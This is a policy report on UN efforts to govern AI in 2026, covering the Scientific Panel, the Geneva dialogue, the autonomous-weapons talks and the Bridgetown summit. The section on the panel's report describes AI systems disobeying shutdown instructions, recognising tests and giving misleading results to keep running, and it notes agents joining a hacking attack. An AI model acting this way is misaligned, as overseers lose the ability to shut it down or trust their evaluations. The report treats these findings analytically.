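The US representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. AP identified her as Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, and reported that she refused to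 "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. She also complained about the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel's members.

Under resolution 79/325, the panel may not prescribe policy and the dialogue is only for discussion, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the UN was trying to regulate AI. The same US administration had let the resolution pass six months earlier. Its objection to the panel "as currently constituted" could mean that it disliked these members, or how they were chosen, rather than the idea of a panel. But Lovelace's remark that AI governance was not for the UN "to dictate" suggests a broader objection.

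A more plausible version of the American worry is that the panel could influence rules without making them. Governments that trust its findings may base laws on them, and those laws would apply to American companies selling abroad. Governments had also agreed to look for common understandings in 2027. A country that leads in AI and doubts the judgement of the other 192 has some reason to object early. Even so, the vote showed that few of them shared the objection. American allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel alongside China and Russia.

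Few delegations answered the overreach charge directly. According to the United Nations' summary, Spain, also speaking for Costa Rica, argued that AI creates an interdependence that "demands governance frameworks that no State can build by itself". Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted the vote and repeated the bloc's call for frameworks that include developing countries. Mexico also regretted the vote and praised the list's balance.

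Other states told the panel what they expected of it. Cyprus, speaking for the European Union and several other countries, asked the panel's members to protect their scientific independence. The United Kingdom wanted them to agree and publish rules on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements. China asked them to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of its Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, citing his links to Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank.

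None of these delegations, in the summary, mentioned the danger of losing control of AI. The panel itself soon did.

### What the panel wrote about control

The 40 members had less than five months to prepare their first report. They elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio had signed the extinction statement in 2023, and Ressa is a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. Guterres introduced the report in New York on 1 July 2026, and both co-chairs joined remotely. His remarks are in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026).

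In its executive summary, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) pays particular attention to AI agents, which it defines as systems that can plan and act on their own towards a goal, using whatever tools they have. It cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete had doubled every four to seven months. If that continued, agents would soon finish jobs that take human programmers days or weeks. The members expected large benefits from this, and gave the example of automated chemistry laboratories that had discovered materials more than ten times faster.

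They wrote that "reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking" and that there were "no scientific guarantees" that agents would follow their instructions. They reported growing evidence of agents violating them. In laboratory settings, AI systems had disobeyed safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading systems were also getting better at recognising tests and at producing misleading results that favoured their continued operation. Several agents working together might also create new risks.

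Models' ability to recognise tests is a particular problem for anyone who wants an AI inspectorate. Unlike a stock of uranium, a model might behave differently when inspected, so even an agency with full access to it could pass a dangerous system as safe. Inspectors could still count chips and check whether a company had declared its training runs, but they would need better science to judge the finished model.

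The laboratory results show that some systems can resist shutdown under conditions researchers set up. They do not establish how often this would happen in ordinary use or whether a system could keep resisting determined operators. The panel makes the more modest claim that nobody can currently guarantee it won't happen, which is harder to dispute.

The panel warned that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Its immediate example was misuse by private individuals with little expertise, in fields such as cybersecurity, biotechnology and finance. The same paragraph then discusses control, so "catastrophic" probably applies to that too. The executive summary does not use "extinction" or "existential". Panel members were limited to existing research and had to find wording that 40 people of very different backgrounds could accept.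 Either constraint could explain the omission.

That breadth also gives the report much of its authority. The members included two Americans, two Chinese, a Russian and an Iranian, all serving in a personal capacity. They described the contents as a "broad consensus", although nobody had to endorse every point. Advocates of stronger rules can now tell sceptical governments that experts appointed by the Assembly see no reliable way to control highly autonomous AI, but those governments can point to the report's disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the UN or of any government.

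The panel also described an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence before they make serious decisions, but may get it too late to act. The Advisory Body had similarly warned in 2024 against waiting for a threat to emerge, and had recommended a panel to gather evidence. The panel added that independent institutions for assessing AI's capabilities and risks "remain embryonic", and that most countries, including many rich ones, lacked the expertise to judge the most capable models.

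The co-chairs declined to make recommendations. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports their argument that recommendations would politicise the panel's role as a source of evidence. They were probably right, given the American reaction in February, and resolution 79/325 left them little choice in any case.

The panel planned briefs on AI and the environment, child safety, and how well existing governance instruments work. None of these briefs is about controlling autonomous agents, though the one on governance instruments could touch on it. According to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, the next annual report will be ready for the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

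### Guterres in Geneva

The first full dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. In his opening speech, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, Guterres drew three warnings from the science: AI was spreading faster than institutions could adapt, a handful of companies and countries controlled the most advanced systems, and machine-made lies could be as persuasive as the truth.

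Guterres raised the issue of human control when he discussed speed. He said AI systems were "making choices with less and less human oversight", and that institutions built for machines that follow commands were "not ready for machines that decide". He added that "some lines, once crossed, cannot be uncrossed". These remarks were closer to the scientists' fears than anything he had said in Paris or at the launch of the dialogue. But he did not mention the panel's most striking findings, that nobody could guarantee an agent would obey and that some systems had disobeyed to avoid being shut down.

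He then named four priorities.

**Safety.** Guterres asked for "common baselines for frontier systems, common methods to evaluate and verify risks". These requests come closest to what an inspectorate does, but he did not say who would verify the risks. Most of the passage was about children. He proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge under which companies would test systems for children under independent oversight, prevent and report sexual images of children, and connect a child in distress to a human.

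In AI safety, a red line often means a dangerous ability that no developer should create, such as a system that can copy itself without permission. Guterres used the term for limits that protect human rights. He said that AI must not entrench discrimination, and that in justice, healthcare and policing "machines can inform, but humans must decide". Panellists in Geneva used the term similarly, according to ITU, the UN telecommunications agency that helped run the meeting.

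Guterres said that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars the year before, and that public investment in developing countries' AI capacity was "a rounding error" by comparison. He said more than 20 states had nominated centres for a new network to share skills, and that he would soon send the General Assembly his recommendations for a global fund for AI capacity.

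Under the heading of transparency, Guterres wanted companies to disclose the carbon, water and land footprint of their systems, and to power every data centre with renewable energy by 2030. He did not ask them under this heading to disclose test results or accidents.

Guterres then renewed his demand for a ban on autonomous weapons, which were outside the dialogue's remit. Near the end he said that this might be "the last generation able to set the terms on which humanity and machines coexist". This implies that people could permanently lose the ability to decide, which would count as an existential risk under the researchers' definition. But he did not explain how the loss would happen, and most of what he asked for would do little to prevent it, with the main exception of common testing of frontier systems.

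### What the dialogue produced

Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the meeting with Egriselda López of El Salvador, said nearly 4,000 people had come to Geneva. The United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript, records him as saying that the objective was "not to eliminate differences, but to better understand them". He also hoped for "a sort of San Francisco moment for AI", apparently a reference to the city where governments signed the UN Charter in 1945. But the rules for the Geneva meeting did not call for governments to negotiate or sign anything.

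Under resolution 79/325, the meeting's co-chairs draft a summary of its conclusions, which governments do not negotiate. This helps people worried about catastrophic risk, because the co-chairs can report a warning without getting 193 governments to accept it. Governments are not due to agree on common understandings until the second dialogue.

Governments' priorities were clearer in the preparations than in the speeches. Tanner and colleagues report that six months of consultations drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The people who sent submissions were not a representative sample, but the difference fits what governments had been saying since 2024. In his speech, Guterres listed safety first, like most of the outside groups, and then spent a good deal of time on capacity.

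The United States took part despite having voted against the panel. It sent Katie Strickland, an adviser from the White House science office, who emphasised AI adoption and economic growth. Roberto Viola, speaking for the European Union, asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

Tanner and colleagues also summarise a private discussion among policy specialists later that month, at which several took a "glass-half-full" view of the Geneva meeting. They thought the panel's report had moved the UN's attention beyond capacity-building to safety and security, and some saw the meeting as the first real chance for developing countries to shape AI governance. Others found it too abstract. Participants also said the dialogue was mandated to meet only once more. The resolution itself calls for annual meetings, but governments have so far set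 dates only for 2026 and 2027, and they can end both the panel and the dialogue in their review.

Meanwhile the two leading AI powers were building groups of their own. In late June, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in Washington favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create a new international organisation for AI, which the states in Geneva had not done. China had proposed this World AI Cooperation Organization the year before, and Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, which is very different from an inspectorate.

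## 2023 to November 2026: autonomous weapons and nuclear launch decisions

Governments excluded military AI from the remit of the panel and the dialogue, but Guterres's most specific requests were about weapons. In July 2023 he told the Security Council that governments should conclude a legally binding ban by 2026 on lethal autonomous weapons that work without human control and cannot comply with international humanitarian law, which protects civilians in war. He also urged them, without specifying a legal form or deadline, to agree that human control of nuclear weapons "should never be withdrawn".

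Read strictly, the proposed ban would not have covered weapons that worked without human control but could comply with the law. Elsewhere in the same speech, Guterres backed a ban on all lethal autonomous weapons without human control. He repeated this broader version to the Council in September 2025 and asked for a binding instrument "by next year", as Mishra reported.

Once activated, a lethal autonomous weapon selects a target and attacks without anyone approving the strike. The operator may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A drone does not count if its pilot chooses the target and fires remotely, and an autonomous weapon does not have to use AI. Humanitarian law already applies to these weapons, so commanders must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to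 civilians and take feasible precautions. Governments disagree about whether new rules are also needed.

### The Geneva talks

Diplomats had been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva for nine years before Guterres set his deadline. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks to three informal meetings between 2014 and 2016, after which governments set up a formal expert group. The group meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Members add a separate protocol for each type of weapon, such as mines or incendiary weapons.

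Supporters of a ban often cite the protocol on blinding lasers, which governments adopted in 1995, before any army had used such a weapon. It had 111 members by May 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report on the talks. But the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol. They last adopted one in 2003.

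In November 2023, governments told the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be a treaty or voluntary guidelines. The group had to report to the convention's Review Conference at the end of 2026, and preferably finish a year early, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing by the group's Dutch chair. Governments had accepted roughly the same deadline as Guterres's, but for a list of elements instead of a treaty.

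In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the group's draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, more than 70 countries agreed, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a count by researchers who work with the Stop Killer Robots campaign. The formal process moved much more slowly. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that the members' annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes and that delegations skipped the general debate.

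The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as their chair later told the UN committee preparing the Review Conference. Their definition of an autonomous weapon excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out an attack chooses the specific target and timing.

They also listed measures that would limit such weapons considerably if armies followed them. As 日本時事新聞 summarises the report, governments should:

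- keep the weapons under a responsible human chain of command;
- limit the types of target, the duration and the area of an operation;
- make it possible, where feasible, to switch the weapons off;
- guard against biased data and against "automation bias", people's tendency to trust a machine's judgement too much.

The experts added that people cannot transfer responsibility for an attack to a machine, but they did not agree on any bans. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for humanitarian law, complained that they had mostly restated general principles. It wanted a protocol to ban weapons that target people and weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict. The ICRC said the ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support, but the experts left it out of the final text.

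### Votes in New York

Proposals on autonomous weapons made much more progress in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject, 78/241, by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and asked Guterres to collect governments' views. A year later 166 governments voted for resolution 79/62, which led to consultations in New York. Russia voted against both resolutions.

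One opponent of the 2023 draft told the First Committee that the draft's sponsors wanted to undermine the Geneva expert group, "the only and best forum" for the subject, according to the UN's record of the meeting. A reasonable argument for keeping the talks in one place is that two sets of negotiators could easily produce conflicting rules. But in the Geneva group, a single government can block the others.

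The United States voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions but against the 2025 one. On 29 October 2026, three weeks before the Geneva conference opened, the First Committee called on the convention's members to "advance to negotiations". *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 governments voted for the draft, nine abstained, including China, and five voted against: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

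### The Review Conference of November 2026

Governments came to Geneva with different plans for the expert group. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a new protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested two years. The United States proposed a voluntary document on a much longer timetable.

| Plan | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
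|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted | A document with its legal status left open | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The Americans argued that governments could update a voluntary document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for parliaments to ratify it. They also said that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians if armies used them well, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The point about speed is fair, but a government can also abandon voluntary rules immediately, and it would be most tempted to do so in a war it was losing.

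Russia objected on more basic grounds, with its foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, saying it was "premature" to argue that the time had come for restrictions or bans, according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026). Russia also objected to the presence of observers, including the European Union and civil society groups. The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and delegates moved into informal sessions. On the last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the conference president because he had excluded several non-member states from the negotiations.

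Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives the most detailed account of how the text changed. He works for Lex International, a fund involved in the campaign on these weapons, and wants a treaty. A clear majority had backed Schialer's plan early in the week. By Thursday evening, all its main provisions were in square brackets, which diplomats put around wording they have not agreed on. On Friday and into Saturday morning, supporters of a treaty retreated from a "protocol" to an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. The version on the screen at about 2 a.m. would still have told the experts to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

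Løvold blames Russia for both changes. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, confirmed only that "some delegations" had objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The final document does not name them either. But diplomats gave The Guardian a similar account, which Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* relays. They said Russia deliberately obstructed the talks, while the American delegates looked for a text that everyone could accept. Both countries opposed a binding agreement.

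The positions of the other military powers are less clear. Antena 3 reports that China, Iran, and European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were open to one, but it also lists Britain, France and Germany among the countries that opposed a binding law. The European Union had asked for an "ambitious negotiating mandate" without insisting on a treaty, so a government could support that request while hoping for a voluntary text. China's openness is notable because it had abstained in New York, but consensus broke down before anyone could test its position.

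### What the conference decided

Press reports that the talks will continue to 2028 are correct, but some of the headlines claim too much. Yeni Şafak wrote that countries had agreed to develop an international "pact". The final document, CCW/CONF.VII/11, contains no commitment to a treaty. 日本時事新聞 worked from the adopted version on the website of the UN's disarmament office, and reports these decisions:

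- The experts will write, by consensus, an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how governments can put it into practice.
- They will consider whether the law needs to be codified or developed further.
- They will recommend a legal form for the document, including whether governments should adopt it as a binding protocol.
- They will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and report to the members' meeting in 2028.

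This goes further than the 2023 mandate because the experts must now produce a whole document instead of a list of elements, and have two years instead of three. But they also need consensus to recommend its legal form, so Russia or the United States can block them from recommending a protocol in 2028, just as either could have blocked a negotiating mandate in 2026.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that Guterres had wanted governments to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. She said in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) that the possibility of one was "still open". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are defensible, but governments will not have a treaty by the end of 2026, and they have not agreed to negotiate one.

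### Human control of nuclear weapons

Guterres's nuclear request was easier to accept in principle, because no government says it wants a machine to decide on nuclear war. But the nuclear powers were more willing to endorse it in their own statements than in a UN resolution.

In the Pact for the Future of September 2024, governments promised to pursue the talks on autonomous weapons urgently. They set no deadline for a treaty and did not adopt a rule that only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons. That December, in resolution 79/239, the General Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked Guterres to report on governments' views, mainly on uses other than autonomous weapons. Only Russia and North Korea voted against the resolution. 72news.ru reports that Russia's ambassador to the UN has since said Russia sees no reason for additional limits on military AI.

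In late 2025, the Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of using AI in the systems leaders use to control nuclear weapons. The resolution called for human control and oversight. More than a hundred governments voted for it, the United States and Russia voted against it, and more than forty governments abstained.

The American vote is hard to read as a rejection of human control. In 2022, a year before Guterres made his request, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed in Lima that people, not AI, should control the decision. The United States had a new president by the 2025 vote, but the vote more likely reflected nuclear powers' dislike of other countries setting terms for their most secret systems than a change of mind about the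 principle. A resolution on command systems also covers more than the final decision, which is all the Lima statement addressed.

Before a president decides whether to launch, officers use computers to work out whether an attack is under way. If AI misinterprets the radar and satellite data, a president could keep full control of the decision and still start a war over a false alarm. The automation bias that the Geneva experts warned about would be especially dangerous here, because the president might have only minutes to question the AI's assessment. A rule that humans must decide is therefore worth having but incomplete, and Guterres did not explain which steps before the launch order it should cover.

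Neither pledge includes verification, and Russia joined neither. Still, the Lima statement was the closest two rival nuclear powers came to what Guterres had asked for, and they made it at a private meeting between their presidents. According to Antena 3, the United States said during the week of the Geneva conference that Xi and Donald Trump had also discussed human control of autonomous weapons. The United States still declined to support a binding treaty on these weapons.

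### What the deadline and the votes achieved

The request for a weapons treaty got further than the warning about human survival in that governments had to take a position on it, and 163 of them voted to begin negotiations. No government has had to vote on whether AI could cause human extinction. Because the request was specific, Nakamitsu could also judge within hours that the conference had not met it.

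No binding result followed, however, and it is unclear how much of the progress was due to Guterres. The talks predated his request by years, and the convention's members had their own reasons to want results in 2026, when their Review Conference was due. His deadline probably gave treaty supporters a useful argument. Meanwhile, governments had created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue without a vote, and these place much lighter demands on armies and companies.

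There is little sign that the votes changed what the leading military powers do. The United States moved from supporting the resolutions to opposing them. Antena 3 reports that Israel and the United States used AI targeting systems for tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, and that the Pentagon hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the US war with Iran. These reports show that armies were relying more heavily on AI despite the large majorities for the resolutions at the UN. They do not prove that either country used lethal autonomous weapons, because a person may have approved each strike, and public information often does not establish how much people were involved.

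Løvold concludes that governments serious about a treaty must now pursue it outside the convention, as they did with the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They could then adopt real prohibitions without the agreement of Russia or the United States, and might make the weapons harder to defend politically even in countries that stayed out. 日本時事新聞 sets out the opposing case from Japan's position, that a treaty without China, Russia, North Korea and the United States would restrict the countries that joined but not their neighbours' weapons. Supporters of a treaty have to choose between stronger rules for fewer armies and two more years of talks that any member can block.

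## September to December 2026: Guterres calls AI an existential threat and asks for a risk framework

Guterres said little about human survival in his main AI speeches of 2025, but by September 2026 the subject was hard to avoid. According to METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, about 700 AI agents in an OpenAI test of hacking skills had joined an attack in July on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for leading companies and governments to coordinate a slowdown in AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the idea. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* lists Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta among the executives who instead wanted investment and rapid development to continue.

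In June 2023 Guterres complained that it was unclear what some company heads meant when they asked for regulation. Several of them had now asked for something fairly specific, a coordinated slowdown. This might suit companies that are already ahead, but it would also cost them money.

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, had spoken out before Amodei did. On 7 September he told the Human Rights Council in Geneva that advanced AI could pose "an existential risk to humanity" if left unchecked. Raja (2026) reported for the Third World Network that Türk asked for "cast-iron guarantees" on the safety and security of AI "before it is too late". Türk was more specific than Guterres usually is, because he said the risk was to humanity.

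### Three existential threats

Guterres told reporters in New York on 16 September that "runaway artificial intelligence" was the first of three existential threats, ahead of the climate crisis and deepening inequalities. This was the plainest statement of the danger he had yet made in his own name. He did not attribute the warning to scientists and developers, as he had in the summer of 2023, or soften it to "serious, even existential", as he had in Davos in January 2024.

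It is less clear what Guterres meant by "runaway". Sputnik's headline used "AI Control-Loss", which is how many AI researchers would understand the word. But in Davos Guterres had applied it to the development of AI without guardrails, which would mean that the industry is out of control, whether or not the AI systems are. He may have meant both. Since the same list included inequality, a government could agree with the whole sentence without accepting that AI might kill everyone.

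Most of his other remarks that day were about competition. "The world cannot afford a race to the bottom on AI safety," he said, according to Business Standard. He called national action "essential" and global coordination "indispensable". He also wanted a shared understanding of when increasingly powerful systems might need stronger safeguards or "additional measures", which could mean anything from more testing to a halt in training.

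Guterres asked the countries with the greatest capacity in frontier AI to establish contact, exchange information and agree on some common guardrails, to avoid a race that could one day lead to "a gigantic disaster at global level". This was a realistic place to start, because a few governments have authority over nearly all the leading developers. It was also an unusual proposal for a UN Secretary-General, since it would leave most of the UN's 193 member states waiting for others to agree.

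Part of it happened quickly. On 25 September, after Donald Trump had met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, Axios reported. Both governments had their own reasons to want this, and a channel for reporting incidents falls short of common guardrails. That month Trump had also called the idea that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX" and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "SICK conspiracy". He could believe that and still want a channel to Beijing, but he is unlikely to accept limits on American companies to prevent a danger he thinks others invented.

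A reporter suggested that the following week's gathering of world leaders in New York would be the perfect occasion for an AI summit. Guterres replied that there was not enough time to prepare one. He thought a serious international summit would make sense "at the right moment", and said it must include governments, companies, scientists and civil society.

### Responsible pacing

On 22 September, in his last annual address to the General Assembly, Guterres asked for "responsible pacing" and a multilateral risk management framework for AI. In Davos in 2024 he had asked governments to work with technology companies on "risk management frameworks". He now wanted a single framework that countries would share.

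The request for pacing was a bigger change. In June 2023, Guterres had doubted that a pause in AI development would solve the problem, because pauses often end with everything going on as before. Pacing avoids that objection if developers tie their speed to progress on safety instead of to a date. Guterres made that connection in Barbados two months after the request, saying that the evolution of AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety", according to the UN's own report, carried by allAfrica (2026).

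Taken literally, this rule would mean that anyone building highly autonomous AI was already going too fast, because the Scientific Panel had written in July that reliable methods for keeping control of such systems were lacking. Guterres did not draw this conclusion. He said in Barbados that the aim was "not to stop innovation or spread fear".

Pacing also requires someone to judge whether safety is keeping up, and each developer has to believe that its rivals are slowing down too. A shared testing framework could help with that judgement but would do much less to build trust, because a company that suspects a competitor of racing ahead would want more reassurance than voluntary standards provide.

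Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Special Envoy for Digital and Emerging Technologies, counted 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI in New York that week, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The figures show how far the subject had spread, but they don't distinguish leaders who worried about being left out of AI from those who worried about losing control of it.

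### The Security Council on 23 September

Altman and Amodei, the heads of two of the companies whose systems were causing the alarm, briefed the Security Council the day after Guterres's address. The Council had heard from a co-founder of Anthropic in July 2023.

The United States and China took opposite positions. According to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ*, the American representative firmly opposed global governance of AI development and what they called shifting responsibility onto international organisations. China called for restrictions and close cooperation for the sake of security. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, said the opposing position would help "some major powers" try to preserve their technological superiority through monopoly and digital hegemony. CNews, a Russian technology news site, covers both speeches in only a few lines, so it is probably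 more reliable on the general positions than on the details of what each speaker meant.

The American argument deserves more serious consideration than Fu gave it. Only a national government can search a company's offices, fine it or put its directors on trial, and voters can remove a government that does this badly. Guterres himself had said that national action was essential. But national action does not help a country whose people are harmed by a foreign company's system, and the United States offered such countries little beyond its own good judgement. Trump told the Assembly that his country was well ahead of China and everyone else in AI and intended to stay ahead.

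China's position also served its interests. International restrictions hold back the leading country more than the one in second place, and Fu's complaint about monopoly continued a quarrel over American export and investment controls that had run through the 2024 negotiations. But the 2026 call for restrictions was not simply an improvised reply to Washington. China's ambassador had told the Council in July 2023 that people must be able to stop AI at critical moments, when far fewer company heads were asking for this.

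Each side had a veto, so no binding decision was possible. Mediafax reports that in the same month Trump brought several technology companies together to accept a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety. This kept the issue at the national level, as his diplomats preferred.

### Two calls by groups of states

Some governments acted without waiting for the rest of the UN's 193 member states. Norway and Finland led a call to control frontier AI models, meaning the most capable ones. A summit hosted by French president Emmanuel Macron produced a second text, the Paris Call for AI Security.

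Reports differ on how many signed them:

| Call | Gill, 20 November | Macron, 23 November |
|---|---|---|
| Norway and Finland | 32 states and the European Commission | No figure |
| Paris | 17 states and 10 AI developers | 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders |

Both Paris figures may be right, since one more country and one more company could have joined over the weekend. The two men also used different units. A "head of state or government" is a person, who may sign without committing the state in the same way. For the other call, a total of 33 would be misleading because the European Commission is the executive of the European Union, not a state.

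Only about a sixth of the UN's members supported the Norwegian and Finnish call, and about a tenth supported the Paris Call. But group statements have an advantage over the texts that the General Assembly adopts by consensus, because a government that dislikes the wording can decline to join but cannot insist on a weaker text for everyone else. The signatories can therefore name dangers such as the loss of control over frontier models, which the Assembly's resolutions on civilian AI had never named.

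The call does not commit anyone who stayed away. To address this, Macron argued in a video message to the Barbados summit that companies should have to agree to the principles of the Paris Call before they could sell in a market. Countries already enforce civil aviation standards this way. For AI, the threat of exclusion would be credible only if the governments of large markets made it together. A developer might give up sales in one medium-sized country rather than change how it trains its models, but it could hardly give up all of Europe.

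The Paris Call includes developers, while the Norwegian and Finnish call, as Gill described it, has the support of only governments and the Commission. Including developers brings in the companies that would have to change their practices, but it also makes it harder to agree on anything they would find expensive.

### The summit in Bridgetown

The UN and Barbados held the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026, less than ten weeks after Guterres said he wanted an international summit "at the right moment". The UN had expected about 150 participants, in person and online. More than 250 took part, from governments, technology companies, AI safety bodies, universities and civil society, according to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026), a report for China's state news agency. Military AI was again off the agenda.

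In his opening speech Guterres went back to attributing the gravest warning to others. He referred to scientists and pioneers of the technology who had warned of serious, "including existential", threats. When the people developing AI say the risks could be profound, he said, "the world has a responsibility to take those warnings seriously". Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations* quotes the passage. He had told reporters much the same in June 2023. The September sentence about three existential threats did not become his standard wording, perhaps because he was hosting governments whose agreement he wanted, and it helped to cite people they could not accuse of seeking power for the UN.

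He made a bolder claim about power. In a public conversation with Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, he said that power had once moved between countries but was now moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons". He called this the biggest transfer of power in human history and said that the institutions created after the Second World War, including the UN, were not equipped for it. Historians might dispute that it is the biggest, but his observation that power is moving to companies is sound enough, given that the heads of two companies had just briefed the Security Council on whether their own products were safe.

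Guterres also said that 111 of the countries at the Geneva dialogue in July had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. He cannot have meant this literally, because every member state had been able to join the Assembly's negotiations on AI since 2024. He was probably thinking of earlier summits, such as the one at Bletchley Park, to which the hosts invited only some governments.

### What the framework would contain

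Guterres described the framework most fully at the closing press conference, where he listed six elements. Governments had already endorsed weaker versions of most of them in 2024, in the US-led resolution and the Global Digital Compact.

| Element | What governments had agreed by 2024 | What the framework would add |
|---|---|---|
| Shared safety measures | Each country acts according to its own priorities | Measures that countries hold in common |
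| Common approaches to testing | Encouragement to test systems before release | Methods similar enough for countries to compare results |
| Clear safeguards and standards | A call for standards that uphold safety | Agreement on what those standards are |
| Basic transparency requirements | Encouragement to share information about risks | A minimum that developers disclose |
| Independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models | Outsiders may report flaws, but nobody has the job of checking | Evaluators who do not work for the developer |
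| Support for every country | Help on agreed terms, without a fund | Help with applying the safety measures |

The fifth element matters most to anyone worried about losing control of AI. Most of what outsiders know about the newest models comes from their developers, who decide which tests to run and which results to publish. An independent evaluator could run its own tests. But Guterres did not settle who the evaluators would be, who would pay them, or whether a company could refuse them access.

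Gill had tried to calm fears of a new regulator three days earlier. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," he said, describing a framework that countries could use to build their own systems for AI safety. As he described it, each country would handle its own oversight, and only the methods would be international. Guterres's opening speech is consistent with that description. WAM (2026), the news agency of the United Arab Emirates, reports that he did not assume one model would suit everyone and wanted national approaches to work together through comparable assessments and common terminology.

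If safety institutes in Norway and India test the same model with the same methods, a third country can rely on their work without paying for its own laboratory. It learns little from their results if they use different tasks and definitions of "dangerous". Countries can also learn from each other's accidents. Guterres wanted them to be more open about serious incidents and about near misses, in which something went wrong but did no harm, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Although airlines had the advantage that crashes are hard to hide, they learned a great deal about safety through this kind of openness.

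Many countries would need the help. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams to respond to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six. The Bank classifies more countries as high-income than as low-income, so the totals exaggerate the gap between typical countries in each group, but at most six low-income countries can have their own team.

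Language is another reason to test locally. In a brief on building AI capacity released the day before the summit, the Scientific Panel highlighted the value of countries testing systems in their own languages. Vukosi Marivate, a panel member from the University of Pretoria, said models performed much worse in some languages, including African ones and Caribbean creoles, Berliner Zeitung reported. Models can also be less safe in these languages. If a developer has tested its safeguards only in English, neither it nor the Nigerian government knows whether they work in Yoruba.

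### How small states would protect themselves

Mottley agreed with suggestions that an AI company should pay for the damage if its agent breaks into a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to shut out the company's models in a crisis, allAfrica reported. She argued that the ability to say "no more" should be "a condition of the sale".

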